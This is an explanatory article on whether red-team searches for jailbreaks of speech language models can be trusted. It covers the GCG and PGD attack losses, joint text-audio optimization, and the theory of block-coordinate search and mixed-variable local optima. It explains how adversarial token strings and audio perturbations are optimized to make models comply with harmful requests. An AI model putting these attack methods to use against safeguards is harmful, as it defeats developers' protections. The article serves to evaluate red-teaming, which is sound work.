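# Can red teams trust search results over text and audio inputs combined?

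## Searching for model failures in text and sound at once

An AI red team is a group of people, a program, or both, that looks for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. The practice grew out of computer security, where companies have long hired specialists to attack their own systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In a chat model, the flaw is usually a failure to refuse a request that developers trained it to decline. The red team looks for a wording or a sound that makes the model comply, and practitioners call such an input a jailbreak.

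Some red-teamers write inputs by hand, and others use a search program to generate them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, the best current practice combines the two. The agenda reports that both people and algorithms consistently draw harmful behaviour from the most capable models, but that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. A team that finds nothing may therefore have tested a robust model or searched badly, and its report can look the same either way.

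Searching for failures is harder when a model accepts speech as well as text. Text reaches the model as tokens. Each token is a discrete variable, meaning that it takes one value from a fixed vocabulary. Sound reaches the model as a waveform, a list of numbers that record air pressure many thousands of times a second. Search methods treat each of these numbers as continuous, meaning that it can change by any amount. A red team that may alter both the text and the recording therefore works in a mixed search space, which contains both discrete and continuous variables.

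### Turning misbehaviour into a loss

Most inputs do not produce a failure, so a search program needs a score by which to compare two inputs that have both failed to produce one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built theirs on an observation from hand-written jailbreaks: a model that begins its answer by agreeing to a request tends to go on and fulfil it. They fixed an agreeing opening phrase, y, and searched for extra tokens that made the model likely to start with it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given everything before it, so the probability of the whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, added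 a recording to the picture. For one request q, the loss becomes

L(s, d) = −log p(y | q, s, x + d)

where s is the string of added tokens, x is the original recording and d is the change to its waveform, one number per sample. The search looks for the s and d that make L as small as possible, with every entry of d confined between −ε and ε so that the altered recording stays close to the original. Krishnan and colleagues averaged this loss over several requests, since they wanted one pair (s, d) that would work for all of them.

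A loss of 0 means that the model is certain to open with y. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a million gives 13.8. If the loss is below 0.69, the whole phrase has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens must too, and a model that always picks its most probable next token will produce the phrase.

The loss is only a proxy for the failure, though, and doesn't always track it. Zou and colleagues tuned added tokens on open models and, as the search went on, tested them on other companies' models. Success on those models rose while the loss was dropping steeply, then began to decline as the loss flattened out. When a search finds nothing, the more important problem is that a model can comply without ever using the phrase y. Even a proof that L stays high everywhere would rule out only responses that open with y.

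### How the two searches move

For the waveform, the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied as a general way of attacking image classifiers. The gradient g is a list of slopes, one per sample, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that sample moves. PGD takes a small step against the slopes and then clips the result back into the allowed range:

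d_new = clip(d − η g/‖g‖, −ε, ε)

Here η is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If ε is 0.001 and a step brings one sample's change to 0.0012, clipping reduces it to 0.001. Krishnan and colleagues used this form. Mądry and colleagues used only the sign of each gradient component. They also increased the loss, whereas this version decreases it, because their loss measured how wrong the classifier was.

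Tokens do not allow small steps. There is no token a thousandth of the way from one word to another. The natural substitute would be to try every possible replacement of a single token and keep the best, but Zou and colleagues judged this "not feasible" and devised greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeats four operations:

1. For each position in s, the program uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change with each vocabulary token in that position.
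2. It keeps a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. It draws a number of single-token swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each, which gives their exact losses.
4. It adopts the tested swap with the lowest loss.

The first operation estimates the effect of a swap by extending a slope in a straight line, but a swap is a jump, so one that would have lowered the loss a great deal can miss the shortlist. A good swap that makes the shortlist may still go untested by chance. In their comparison of methods, Zou and colleagues used 20 adjustable tokens and tested 512 swaps per step for 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token string has 1,999,980 single-token swaps, so each step would test about one in 3,900 of them. The entire run would make 256,000 tests, too few to cover every single-token swap for even one string.

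Both methods need gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Developers have the weights of their own models, but outsiders have them only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, however, that attackers may also use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

Krishnan and colleagues tried the combination on four speech models, putting the two updates in one loop. Each pass takes a PGD step on the waveform, then a GCG step on the tokens with the new waveform held fixed. The text and the sound are each what optimization calls a block, a group of variables that a method updates together while holding the rest fixed.

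### Where such a search can stop

A toy problem shows the different kinds of points where a search can stop. Suppose there are only two texts, A and B, and the change to the sound is a single number d between −1 and 1. The loss is 2 + d² with text A and 3 − 3d with text B.

| | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Text B | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The global optimum is text B with d = 1, where the loss is 0. Suppose a search has reached text A with d = 0, where the loss is 2. Moving d in either direction raises the loss, and switching to text B while keeping d at 0 raises it to 3. This point is a blockwise optimum because changing either block alone doesn't lower the loss, even though switching to text B and moving d to 1 together would lower it to 0.

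Whether the same point is also a local optimum depends on which points count as near it, because a local optimum is a point no worse than every point in a stated neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood includes every change of text combined with a move of at most 0.2 in d. The best value the search can then reach with text B is 2.4, so text A with d = 0 is a local optimum. If the permitted move is 0.5 instead, text B offers 1.5, and text A with d = 0 is no longer a local optimum. The result changes when the permitted move passes one third. For purely continuous variables, "near" has an obvious meaning, and the size of the neighbourhood seldom matters much as long as it is small. But "near" has no obvious meaning for tokens, and formal definitions of a mixed local optimum differ over how much the continuous variables may move once a discrete one has changed.

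A stationary point meets a weaker condition, which is that no small permitted change to the continuous variables lowers the loss to first order, that is, judging by slopes alone. Text A with d = 0 qualifies because the slope there is zero. Text B with d = 1 has a slope of −3, so the loss would keep falling if d could grow, but the point still qualifies because d is at its limit and clipping undoes any further increase. PGD can stop at either point, and its update doesn't show which one has loss 2 and which has loss 0.

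A search that changes one block at a time and accepts only improvements would stay at text A permanently. GCG, as Zou and colleagues published it, adopts the best of the swaps it has tested even if that swap is worse than the current string. It could therefore move to text B at a loss of 3, after which PGD would reach the global optimum. This rule happens to help here, but in another example it would move the search away from a good point, so programs usually store the best pair found so far, as Krishnan and colleagues' program did.

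A search converges when its successive points, or their losses, settle down. If the search records the best text-audio pair found so far, that pair's loss never rises and cannot go below zero, so it always converges, whatever the method and however poor the pair. Even random guessing would produce a curve that flattens. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that no better input exists. The usual remedy is to restart the search from many other points and check whether the results agree.

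For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and ran it until the loss levelled off. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that better optima would be hard to find with gradients alone, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist. The result is reassuring about gradient search on small images. However, it covers only continuous variables and is weak evidence about token strings, where two neighbouring points can have quite different losses.

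### The size of the space

A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 100,000^20, or 10^100, forms. A computer testing a billion strings a second since the universe began would have checked about 4 × 10^26 of them.

A digital recording has discrete values, so its variants can be counted too. One second of 16-bit sound at 16,000 samples a second has 16,000 samples, each at one of 65,536 levels between −1 and 1, spaced 1/32,768 apart. Krishnan and colleagues let each sample move by at most 0.001 of full scale, or 32.8 spacings. A sample can therefore stay where it is or move up or down by as many as 32 levels, which gives 65 possibilities. One second of sound then has 65^16,000, or about 10^29,000, variants, all of them very close to the original. Combining them with the text multiplies the total by 10^100, which adds only 100 to the exponent.

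The space is finite but too large to enumerate. The search is hard because the effect of one token in a language model depends on the other tokens and on the sound, just as the merit of text B in the toy problem depended on d. If each token contributed to the loss independently, a program could find the best string even in a space this large by trying 100,000 tokens in each of 20 positions, two million tests in all, and any blockwise optimum would be a global one.

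PGD computes sample values more precisely than a 16-bit file can store them, so saving the recording rounds each sample by up to half a level. That is small compared with the permitted change of 32 levels, but it happens in all 16,000 samples at once, so a red team can be sure of a failure only after running the model on the saved file.

### What a find proves and what a null result proves

If an input makes the model fail, and someone else can reproduce the failure, that proves failures exist, no matter how the red team found the input. But if a search ends without finding a failure (a null result), it must have been complete to prove that no input in the region fails, because that claim covers every input.

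Given enough time, a complete search either finds a failure or proves that none exists in the stated region. Researchers who verify neural networks mathematically use almost the same definition. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a verifier is complete if it produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time, and sound if its counterexamples are genuine and its proofs valid. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cautions that usage varies between authors. An incomplete search, such as PGD or GCG, can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Verification researchers use "incomplete" slightly differently. According to *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), an incomplete verifier may fail to find a proof even where the property holds.

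A search can be complete without testing every point, which would be impossible for continuous variables. The common technique, branch and bound, splits the region into parts and calculates a lower bound on the loss in each. In the toy problem, if a loss under 0.5 counts as a failure, one line of algebra rules out text A for every d, because the loss is always at least 2. Text B with d between −1 and 0 is also ruled out, because the loss there is at least 3. For d between 0 and 1 the bound is 0, which doesn't rule out a failure, so the procedure cuts the interval in half. The lower half has a bound of 1.5 and is ruled out. A test at the end of the upper half, d = 1, finds the failure. If the failure threshold had been below zero, the same bounds would have proved that there were no failures.

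Useful bounds are hard to calculate for a large network. Loose bounds exclude nothing, so the procedure keeps splitting until it runs out of time. As of 2019, exhaustive methods had worked only on networks with piecewise linear activations, whose internal units respond in straight-line segments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes methods that give quantitative guarantees as neither common nor practical for frontier models, the most capable ones. It adds that models accepting several kinds of input can have a very large attack surface. A red team working on a large speech model therefore has to choose among incomplete searches.

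A comparison by Zou and colleagues shows how much the choice of search method matters. They took 100 harmful strings and tested whether each of four methods could make an open model, Vicuna-7B, output them exactly, with 20 adjustable tokens and 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA, two older methods, produced none of the strings, AutoPrompt produced 25, and GCG produced 88. A red team using only PEZ would have found no failures, even though the model could produce at least 88 of the strings. The comparison does not show whether the 12 strings GCG missed were impossible to produce under those limits or whether a better search would have succeeded.

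### Three readings of "exhaustively red-teamed"

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main objective of existing red-teaming practice as "coverage", a comprehensive view of everything harmful that a model might do. A report that a model has been exhaustively red-teamed can mean three quite different things.

A claim that a search was exhaustive, read literally, means that the team tried every input or proved that the untried ones cause no failures. This is a claim about the model, and it requires the team to state which region of inputs it covers and what counts as a failure. Teams can search small regions exhaustively. For example, a team could test all 100,000 single-token additions to one request, with the recording unchanged, and report that it had done so. Adding two tokens already gives ten billion possible strings. With 20 tokens and a second of sound, a team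 can't establish the literal claim without proofs that nobody can yet supply for a large model.

More often the phrase means that the team tried every method known at the time, a claim that quickly goes out of date. *Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents were given more than 30 published attack methods and asked to design better ones. The target was an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for safety. On 40 harmful queries not used in the search, the best published method got past the model 47.5% of the time, and the best new one 80%. Against a second model, trained to resist this sort of attack, the figures were 82% and 100%. Most of the gain came from recombining parts of old methods and adjusting their settings, so a team that had run every method only as published would have missed the new attacks.

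The phrase can also mean that the team spent its whole budget of hours, queries or computation. A fixed budget is the right basis for comparing two attack methods, and *Claudini* used one for that purpose. Spending the whole budget shows how much effort the team made. What the results show about the model depends on how the team's attempts relate to those that real attackers would make. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) develops this point for attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeed. Such a rate can measure safety only under certain conditions, and the paper's argument starts from a stated threat model that assigns probabilities to what attackers do. Without that model, zero successes in ten thousand attempts shows only that those attempts failed.

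Developers' statements mostly fit the budget reading, even where they sound stronger. In June 2026 Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that the company called the effort extensive and was disputing an alleged jailbreak shortly after the launch. Even if the allegation were correct, it would not contradict the word "extensive", which describes how much work the testers did, not how the safeguards handle inputs they never reached.

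## A search by blocks that never settles: Powell's example of 1973

A program that alternates between the sound and the text, improving one block at a time, is using block-coordinate descent, one of the oldest methods in optimization. When every block is a single variable, the method is called coordinate descent. In the strictest version, exact minimization, the program finds the best value for a block before moving to the next. Looser versions take only one downhill step on each block before moving on. Wright (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, suggests that practitioners have long liked the method because it is so obvious, and that researchers may have neglected it because it looks unsophisticated.

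The method is especially useful when the blocks differ in kind. Peng and Vidal (2023), in *Block Coordinate Descent on Smooth Manifolds*, give the example of aligning two clouds of points without knowing which points match. Each possible match is a yes-or-no variable, and the transformation that carries one cloud onto the other is a matrix of continuous numbers. Least squares finds the best matrix for a given set of matches. Finding the best matches for a given matrix is an assignment problem, which algorithms can also solve exactly in reasonable time. Neither technique can handle both blocks together, but a program can alternate between them. A search over text and sound alternates for the same reason, since PGD can't choose a token and GCG can't adjust a waveform.

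In 1973 the British mathematician Michael Powell showed that a search by blocks may never settle, even with only three variables. This can happen even when each step finds the exact minimum over one block, which ensures that the loss never rises.

### Powell's function

Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*, constructed differentiable functions on which the search path tends to a closed loop, and the gradient stays well away from zero all the way round. The example that later surveys reproduce is

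f(x1, x2, x3) = −(x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3) + max(|x1| − 1, 0)² + max(|x2| − 1, 0)² + max(|x3| − 1, 0)²

Each product lowers the loss when its two variables share a sign. Each squared term is zero while its variable lies between −1 and 1 and grows as the variable moves outside that range, so the relevant behavior occurs around the cube with corners at (±1, ±1, ±1).

To update x1 exactly, hold the other two variables fixed and write w = x2 + x3. The only part of f that depends on x1 is −w·x1 + max(|x1| − 1, 0)². Suppose w is positive. The loss then falls as x1 rises to 1. Beyond 1 the slope is −w + 2(x1 − 1), which reaches zero at x1 = 1 + w/2. For negative w the mirror image gives x1 = −(1 + |w|/2). Both cases fit in one formula:

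x1 = sign(x2 + x3) · (1 + |x2 + x3|/2)

The same rule holds for x2 and x3, because f is symmetric in the three variables. If w is zero, every x1 between −1 and 1 is equally good.

Two passes from the point (−1.8, 1.4, −1.2) go as follows.

| Variable updated | Sum of the other two | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | (−1.8, 1.4, −1.2) | 2.880 |
| x1 | 0.2 | (1.1, 1.4, −1.2) | 1.670 |
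| x2 | −0.1 | (1.1, −1.05, −1.2) | 1.268 |
| x3 | 0.05 | (1.1, −1.05, 1.025) | 1.117 |
| x1 | −0.025 | (−1.0125, −1.05, 1.025) | 1.054 |
| x2 | 0.0125 | (−1.0125, 1.00625, 1.025) | 1.026 |
| x3 | −0.00625 | (−1.0125, 1.00625, −1.003125) | 1.013 |

Each new value overshoots ±1 by half as much as the one before, so the points approach the corners of the cube while the signs keep changing. The search visits six of the eight corners, missing only (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), and repeats this cycle every two passes. The loss falls at every update and approaches 1, its value at all six corners. On a plot of the loss, the search would look finished after a few passes, even though each update still moves a variable about 2 units, from one side of the cube to the other.

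None of the six corners is a stationary point. At (1, −1, 1) the slopes for x1, x2 and x3 are 0, −2 and 0, so raising x2 would lower the loss quickly. But it is x1's turn, and updating x1 takes the search to (−1, −1, 1). There x2 has a slope of 0 and x3 has a slope of 2, but it is x2's turn. At each corner, the variable worth changing is the one that comes after the variable about to be updated. If the program updated x2 out of turn after the first pass, x2 would go from −1.05 to 2.0625 and the loss would drop from 1.117 to −4.371.

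The loss can go much lower than that. Along the line (t, t, t) with t at least 1, f equals −3t² + 3(t − 1)², or 3 − 6t. This is −3 at t = 1 and −57 at t = 10, and it falls without limit as t grows. Wright's survey calls the corners (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) minimizers, and an online book chapter, *Non-convergence and Cycling*, gives the loss there as the global minimum even though it also notes that the function is unbounded. At (1, 1, 1) all three slopes are −2, so it is not a stationary point. The two corners would be minimizers if the variables had to stay inside the cube, which may explain the mistake, but the search cycles regardless of whether the corners are minimizers.

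The loop is also fragile, because it depends on the overshoots halving exactly. If the third starting value is −1.200001 instead of −1.2, the nineteenth update leaves x1 on its old side of the cube, the twentieth makes all three variables negative, and the loss then falls without limit. Choosing the variable at random also breaks the loop. Near any of the six corners, the chance of picking the steep variable is one in three, so the probability of still being in the loop after ten updates is (2/3)^10, under 2%. Wright mentions both escapes, but concludes from this and Powell's other examples that block methods can't have the kind of general convergence guarantee for nonconvex functions that full-gradient descent has.

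### Making long steps pay

Powell's search keeps making long moves for gains that shrink towards zero. One remedy is a sufficient-decrease rule, under which the program accepts a step of length r only if it lowers the loss by at least c·r², for a fixed c. With c = 0.1, the first update in the table, which moves x1 by 2.9, has to lower the loss by at least 0.841, and it lowers it by 1.21. The second moves x2 by 2.45 and has to lower the loss by at least 0.600, but it lowers it by only about 0.40, so the program would reject it and look for a shorter step. Amaral, Andreani and colleagues (2020), in *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms*, point out that such a condition forces the distance between successive points to zero. This is because each long step lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only a limited number of times if the loss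 has a lower bound.

Another remedy adds a penalty for moving to each update, such as half the squared distance from the variable's old value. This "proximal" version breaks the loop in Powell's example. Shi, Tu and colleagues (2017) report in *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* that it converges on this example, but the loss has no minimum for it to converge to. From the same start, the first pass ends at (−1.2, −1, −1.8) with a loss of −4.48, and all three variables keep decreasing from there.

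Making every block flat at once can still be much harder than making each one flat in turn. In Powell's cycle, the slope is always zero along the variable just updated but steep along another. Amaral and colleagues give worst-case bounds on the work needed for each goal, for smooth functions whose variables have upper and lower limits, as a waveform's do. With a method that uses second derivatives, cutting the permitted slope tenfold multiplies the bound by about 32 if each block has to meet the target separately, and by 1,000 if all of them have to meet it together.

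### Theorems that rule the cycle out

Several theorems guarantee that a block search doesn't end up like Powell's. Most concern limit points, which are points that the search approaches arbitrarily closely again and again. Powell's search has six limit points, and none of them is stationary.

Wright cites a result of the optimization theorist Dimitri Bertsekas for searches that minimize over each variable in a fixed order. If the minimizer along every coordinate direction, from every point, is unique, then every limit point of the search is stationary. Powell's function does not meet this condition. As the search nears a corner of the cube, the sum of the two variables held fixed nears zero, and at zero the loss is flat along an edge. The search can then cross from one end of the edge to the other while barely reducing the loss.

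Luigi Grippo and Marco Sciandrone removed the uniqueness requirement for searches with only two blocks. In their history of the subject, Peng and Vidal credit them with a 1999 proof for variables without limits. A later paper by Grippo and Sciandrone covers convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Every limit point of a two-block search is stationary if the function is continuously differentiable and each step minimizes exactly over a whole block. The function itself need not be convex.

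A text-and-sound search appears to have two blocks, so this theorem looks like the one a red team would want. Powell's function shows how much the grouping matters. If the program minimizes over x1 and x2 together as one block, its first step from (−1.8, 1.4, −1.2) goes to (−3.2, −3.2, −1.2), where the loss is −8.2, and the cycle never starts.

Neither theorem excludes a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. In *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers*, Song, Shen and Shi (2017) dealt with saddles by using random starting points and taking small gradient steps in each block instead of minimizing exactly. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable everywhere, and its gradient may change by at most K times the distance moved, for some constant K. The program multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size below 1/K. If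 every saddle has a direction of strict downward curvature and the search settles at a single point, that point is a local minimizer with probability one.

The paper's abstract omits the last two conditions, which makes the result sound more general than it is. The theorem identifies where the search settles, assuming that it does. It doesn't cover Powell's search, which uses exact steps on a function whose second derivatives jump at the faces of the cube.

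### Stopping too early, and never stopping

These theorems also depend on smoothness. On a smooth function, the slope in a diagonal direction is a weighted sum of the slopes along the coordinates, so if all the coordinate slopes are zero, every other slope is too. A search that can't improve any block has therefore at least found a stationary point.

The sum no longer works at a crease. Shi and colleagues take the function |x| + 2|y|, whose only minimum is at the origin, and rotate it by 45 degrees. Apart from a constant factor, it becomes |x + y| + 2|x − y|. Its value at (1, 1) is 2. Lowering x alone to 0.9 gives 2.1, and raising it to 1.1 gives 2.3. Changing y alone has the same effect. Lowering both to 0.9 gives 1.8. Exact coordinate search therefore stops at (1, 1), although the function is convex and its minimum is 0. If the function is rotated by 18 degrees instead, the search doesn't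 get stuck, because changing one coordinate can then lower the value.

At the crease, alternating minimization stopped without reaching the lowest loss, but on a smooth convex function it can converge to the lowest loss without ever settling at a point. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization*, constructed such a function with two variables, on which the path of exact alternating minimization spirals around the set of solutions. By Grippo and Sciandrone's theorem the limit points are stationary, and every stationary point of a convex function is a global optimum, so the losses converge to the lowest possible value. A red team would therefore have no reason to mind that the points keep moving.

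### When one of the blocks is text

A set of token strings isn't convex, because there are no permitted values between one token and another. This alone puts a search over text and sound outside Grippo and Sciandrone's theorem. Peng and Vidal proved a version that doesn't require convex sets. It requires a differentiable function, closed sets of permitted values, bounded regions below any given loss, and a unique exact minimizer for each block. Tokens can meet the condition on sets, and one of the paper's examples is the point-matching problem, which has yes-or-no variables.

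In that theorem, Peng and Vidal define "stationary" by the directions from which one can approach a point through other permitted points. Token strings are discrete, so they have no such directions. Every string, even the worst, therefore counts as stationary, and the guarantee applies only to the audio.

The uniqueness condition is nearly impossible for text to meet. If one string is best for some waveforms and a different string is best for others, two strings must tie at some point as the waveform changes smoothly between them. In the toy problem with texts A and B, the tie occurs at d ≈ 0.303, where both have a loss of about 2.09. The condition can hold only if a single string is best for every permitted waveform, and a red team could then choose the text once and search only the sound.

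An exact token step is impractical because it would have to find the best of all possible strings. GCG tests only a sample of single-token swaps and can adopt one that raises the loss. The joint search that Krishnan and colleagues ran is exact in neither block. Song and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the PGD half either, because its proof requires reversible updates and clipping maps many different waveforms to the same one.

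Powell's endless cycle could not occur with text if a program did both steps exactly and changed the text only when that lowered the loss. After each sound step, the loss would be the lowest that the current string allows. Any later change of text would lower it further, so the program could never return to a string it had left. Since there are finitely many strings, it would eventually stop. But it would stop at a blockwise optimum, which can be as poor as text A with d = 0 in the toy problem.

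Random starts don't remove that danger. They can make saddles a negligible risk, as Song and colleagues showed, but a poor local optimum may still attract a large share of starting points. If the toy search picks d at random between −1 and 1, then chooses the best text for that d and the best d for that text, it ends at text A whenever the first d is below 0.303, which happens about 65% of the time.

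These theorems guarantee at most a local minimizer on a nonconvex function, even when the search is purely continuous. If the search also includes tokens, we must first define which strings count as near each other before we can call anything a local minimizer. Stronger guarantees exist for problems with special structure. Wright describes one for filling in the missing entries of a matrix, where alternating between two blocks reaches a true solution if the known entries satisfy a certain condition. Nobody has shown that the loss of a large speech model has comparable structure.

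## What counts as a local optimum when variables are mixed: CatMADS, 2025

A program can measure the distance between two recordings of the same length by subtracting one from the other sample by sample, but there is no equally obvious distance between two tokens. Token numbers are only labels, so tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. Counting mismatches makes every token equally far from every other. A program could instead compare the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens internally, but that is one choice among several. Any claim that a search over text and sound has reached a local optimum depends on how the distance between tokens is defined.

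Calling a point a local optimum means little if its neighbourhood is too small. Nikitina, De Marchi and Gerdts (2024), in *Hybrid optimal control with mixed-integer Lagrangian methods*, point out that a small ball around a point may contain only one setting of the whole-number variables, which makes that setting locally optimal in a weak sense. If a program treated token numbers as coordinates and used a radius of one half, no string would have any neighbours, so every string would count as a local optimum of the text. De Marchi (2024), in *Mixed-integer linearity in nonlinear optimization*, calls the notion of a local minimizer "elusive" for this reason.

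### One design, three neighbourhoods

Even sensible definitions of a neighbourhood can conflict. *Surrogate-based categorical neighborhoods for mixed-variable blackbox optimization* (Audet, Diouane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of designing a mechanical part. The designer chooses from two suppliers, four materials and three cross-sections, making 24 combinations, and sets two continuous variables. The aim is to minimize strain within a budget limit and an ecological limit. Of 96 sampled designs, only one met both limits. It used supplier B, wood and a circular section, and its strain was 28.55.

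Audet and colleagues then held the continuous variables fixed and compared three rules for choosing six neighbours of that design. The simplest selects the designs that differ from it in exactly one choice. The second, based on similarity of strain, gave the same six. All six had lower strain, but each broke a limit, so the original design is a local optimum under both rules. The third rule used statistical models of both the strain and the limits. Four of its six neighbours met the limits, and the best of them, with supplier A, composite material and a square section, had a strain of 8.82.

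That design differs from the original in all three choices. A search that changed one choice at a time and accepted only permitted designs would never have left the original. GCG, the token search described earlier, also changes one token at a time. When it stops improving, a red team can conclude at most that no single-token swap lowers the loss, and only if it has tested every swap.

### How CatMADS searches

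The same group had already built a search method around neighbourhoods of this kind. *CatMADS* (Audet, Diouane and colleagues, 2025) extends mesh adaptive direct search (MADS), an older method for numerical variables, to problems that also contain categories. Engineers use such methods when they can score a design only by running a simulation, so the search works from loss values alone, without gradients.

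CatMADS spends the first 20% of its budget on points spread across the whole space. It starts from the best of them and uses the whole sample to learn a distance between categories. To do this, it predicts the loss at each sampled point from the losses at other points, and adjusts the weight of each category until the predictions are as accurate as possible. It then repeats up to three kinds of test, which the paper calls polls:

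1. The categorical poll holds the numerical variables fixed and tries the nearest combinations of categories.
2. The continuous poll holds the categories fixed and tries points a short distance away in several directions. Audet and colleagues call it the quantitative poll, because it also moves whole-number variables.
3. The extended poll runs only if the other two fail. It takes category changes that made the loss only slightly worse and runs a series of continuous polls from each, in case adjusting the numbers turns the change into an improvement.

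After a success, the program lengthens its steps. After a failure, it shortens them, and it stops when they reach a minimum length.

A tolerance, ξ, defines "slightly worse". If the current loss is f, a category change qualifies for the extended poll only if the new loss is at most f + ξ|f|. ξ is usually 0.05, which was the default in an earlier method, MV-MADS. Audet and colleagues kept this value after comparing it with others.

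CatMADS could not search token strings. The number of neighbours in its categorical poll is the square root of the number of combinations, with a minimum of two. The test problems had at most 25 combinations, so five neighbours were enough. For the 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, the poll would need 10^50 neighbours. The 2026 method also has to list every combination before choosing neighbours, which Audet and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical for very large sets. However, the CatMADS definitions of a local optimum apply to text and sound without change.

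### Four kinds of local minimum

Audet and colleagues distinguish four kinds of local minimum by which types of variable may change together. In their notation, a comma separates types that change one at a time, and a hyphen joins types that change together.

| Kind | Changes that must not lower the loss | Extended poll |
|---|---|---|
| [cat, int, cont] | Categories alone, whole numbers alone, or continuous variables alone | Off |
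| [cat-cont, int] | Categories and continuous variables together, or whole numbers alone | After near misses only |
| [cat-cont, cat-int] | Categories together with either of the other types | After every failed category change |
| [cat-int-cont] | All three types together | Not covered |

In every row, the changes stay within a neighbourhood made up of a chosen set of nearby categories, a few steps for the whole numbers and a small ball for the continuous variables. CatMADS does not cover the strongest kind of minimum, [cat-int-cont], because reaching it could take a very large number of evaluations. For the other three, the theory gives conditions that a minimum has to meet, but a stopping point that meets them may still not be a minimum.

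If a search over text and sound treats the waveform as continuous, it has no whole-number variables, and the four kinds of minimum reduce to two. A [cat, cont] minimum is a blockwise optimum, at least for small changes to the sound and the chosen changes to the text. A [cat-cont] minimum must also be one that no combination of these changes improves. The kind that CatMADS leaves out is then the same as [cat-cont], so the computation it requires is no obstacle here.

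Audet and colleagues tested CatMADS on 32 problems, half of them with constraints, using five random seeds for each. Running the extended poll after every failed category change gives a stronger guarantee, but within a fixed budget the extra evaluations made the results worse at the strictest tolerance than with the 5% rule. With the 5% rule, CatMADS solved about 70% of the unconstrained cases at that tolerance, compared with about 30% for Pymoo, a program that uses a genetic algorithm.

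A program counted as having "solved" a case if it achieved at least 99.999% of the largest improvement that any of the four programs found. The best program therefore counted as successful even if all four missed the global optimum. The 70% is good evidence that CatMADS uses its budget well, but it doesn't show how often the method finds a global optimum.

In a later experiment, Audet and colleagues changed only how CatMADS chose neighbouring categories. On 30 problems with constraints, it solved about 57% of cases at the strictest tolerance when it chose neighbours using models of both the loss and the constraints. With two rules that ignored the constraints, it solved 36% and 33%. The choice of neighbourhood therefore affects which points a search finds, as well as whether a red team can call the point where it stops a local optimum.

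### A definition that leaves the discrete variables free

De Marchi's definition considers all values of the discrete variables, so it doesn't require choosing neighbours for them. Only the real-valued variables have to stay near their current values. A point is a local minimizer if, for some radius Δ greater than zero, no permitted point whose real variables are within Δ of its own has a lower loss, whatever that other point's whole-number variables are. De Marchi wrote the definition for integers, but it doesn't use distances between integers, so it works equally well for tokens.

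De Marchi's definition differs from the one in CatMADS once a string has two tokens. Suppose that, with the sound fixed, the loss is 2 for AA, 3 for AB and BA, and 0 for BB. AA is a local optimum if the neighbourhood consists of single-token swaps, but not under De Marchi's definition, which also allows a change from AA to BB.

De Marchi (2024), in *Affordable mixed-integer Lagrangian methods*, explains that the definition reduces to the ordinary one for continuous problems when there are no whole-number variables. If there are no real variables, a local minimizer has to be a global one, because nothing restricts the search to nearby points. To certify a text-only attack as locally optimal in this sense, a red team would have to rule out every other string, which requires a complete search.

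De Marchi's own algorithm needs less computation because it replaces the loss near the current point with a linear approximation. Existing solvers can often minimize this approximation over all the permitted integers in reasonable time. However, the algorithm checks only a first-order condition, which a point can satisfy without being a local minimizer.

### Two tokens and one sound variable

A variant of the earlier toy problem lets us compare these definitions. The text is a single token, A or B, and the change to the sound is a number d between 0 and 1. The loss is 2 + d² with token A and 4 − 4d with token B. The global optimum is token B with d = 1, written (B, 1), where the loss is 0.

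The point (A, 0), with a loss of 2, is a blockwise optimum because raising d increases the loss, and switching to B with d still at 0 raises it to 4. Powell's search never settled, but a blockwise search that accepts only improvements stays at (A, 0) once it reaches it.

Whether the search ends at (A, 0) depends on where it starts and which block it updates first. Token B has a lower loss than token A when 4 − 4d is less than 2 + d². The two losses are equal at d = √6 − 2, or about 0.45, so a token step chooses B above that value and A below it. A sound step that finds the exact minimum moves d to 0 if the token is A and to 1 if the token is B.

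| Starting token | Token step first | Sound step first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss 0 if d starts above 0.45, otherwise 2 | Loss 2 |
| B | Loss 0 if d starts above 0.45, otherwise 2 | Loss 0 |

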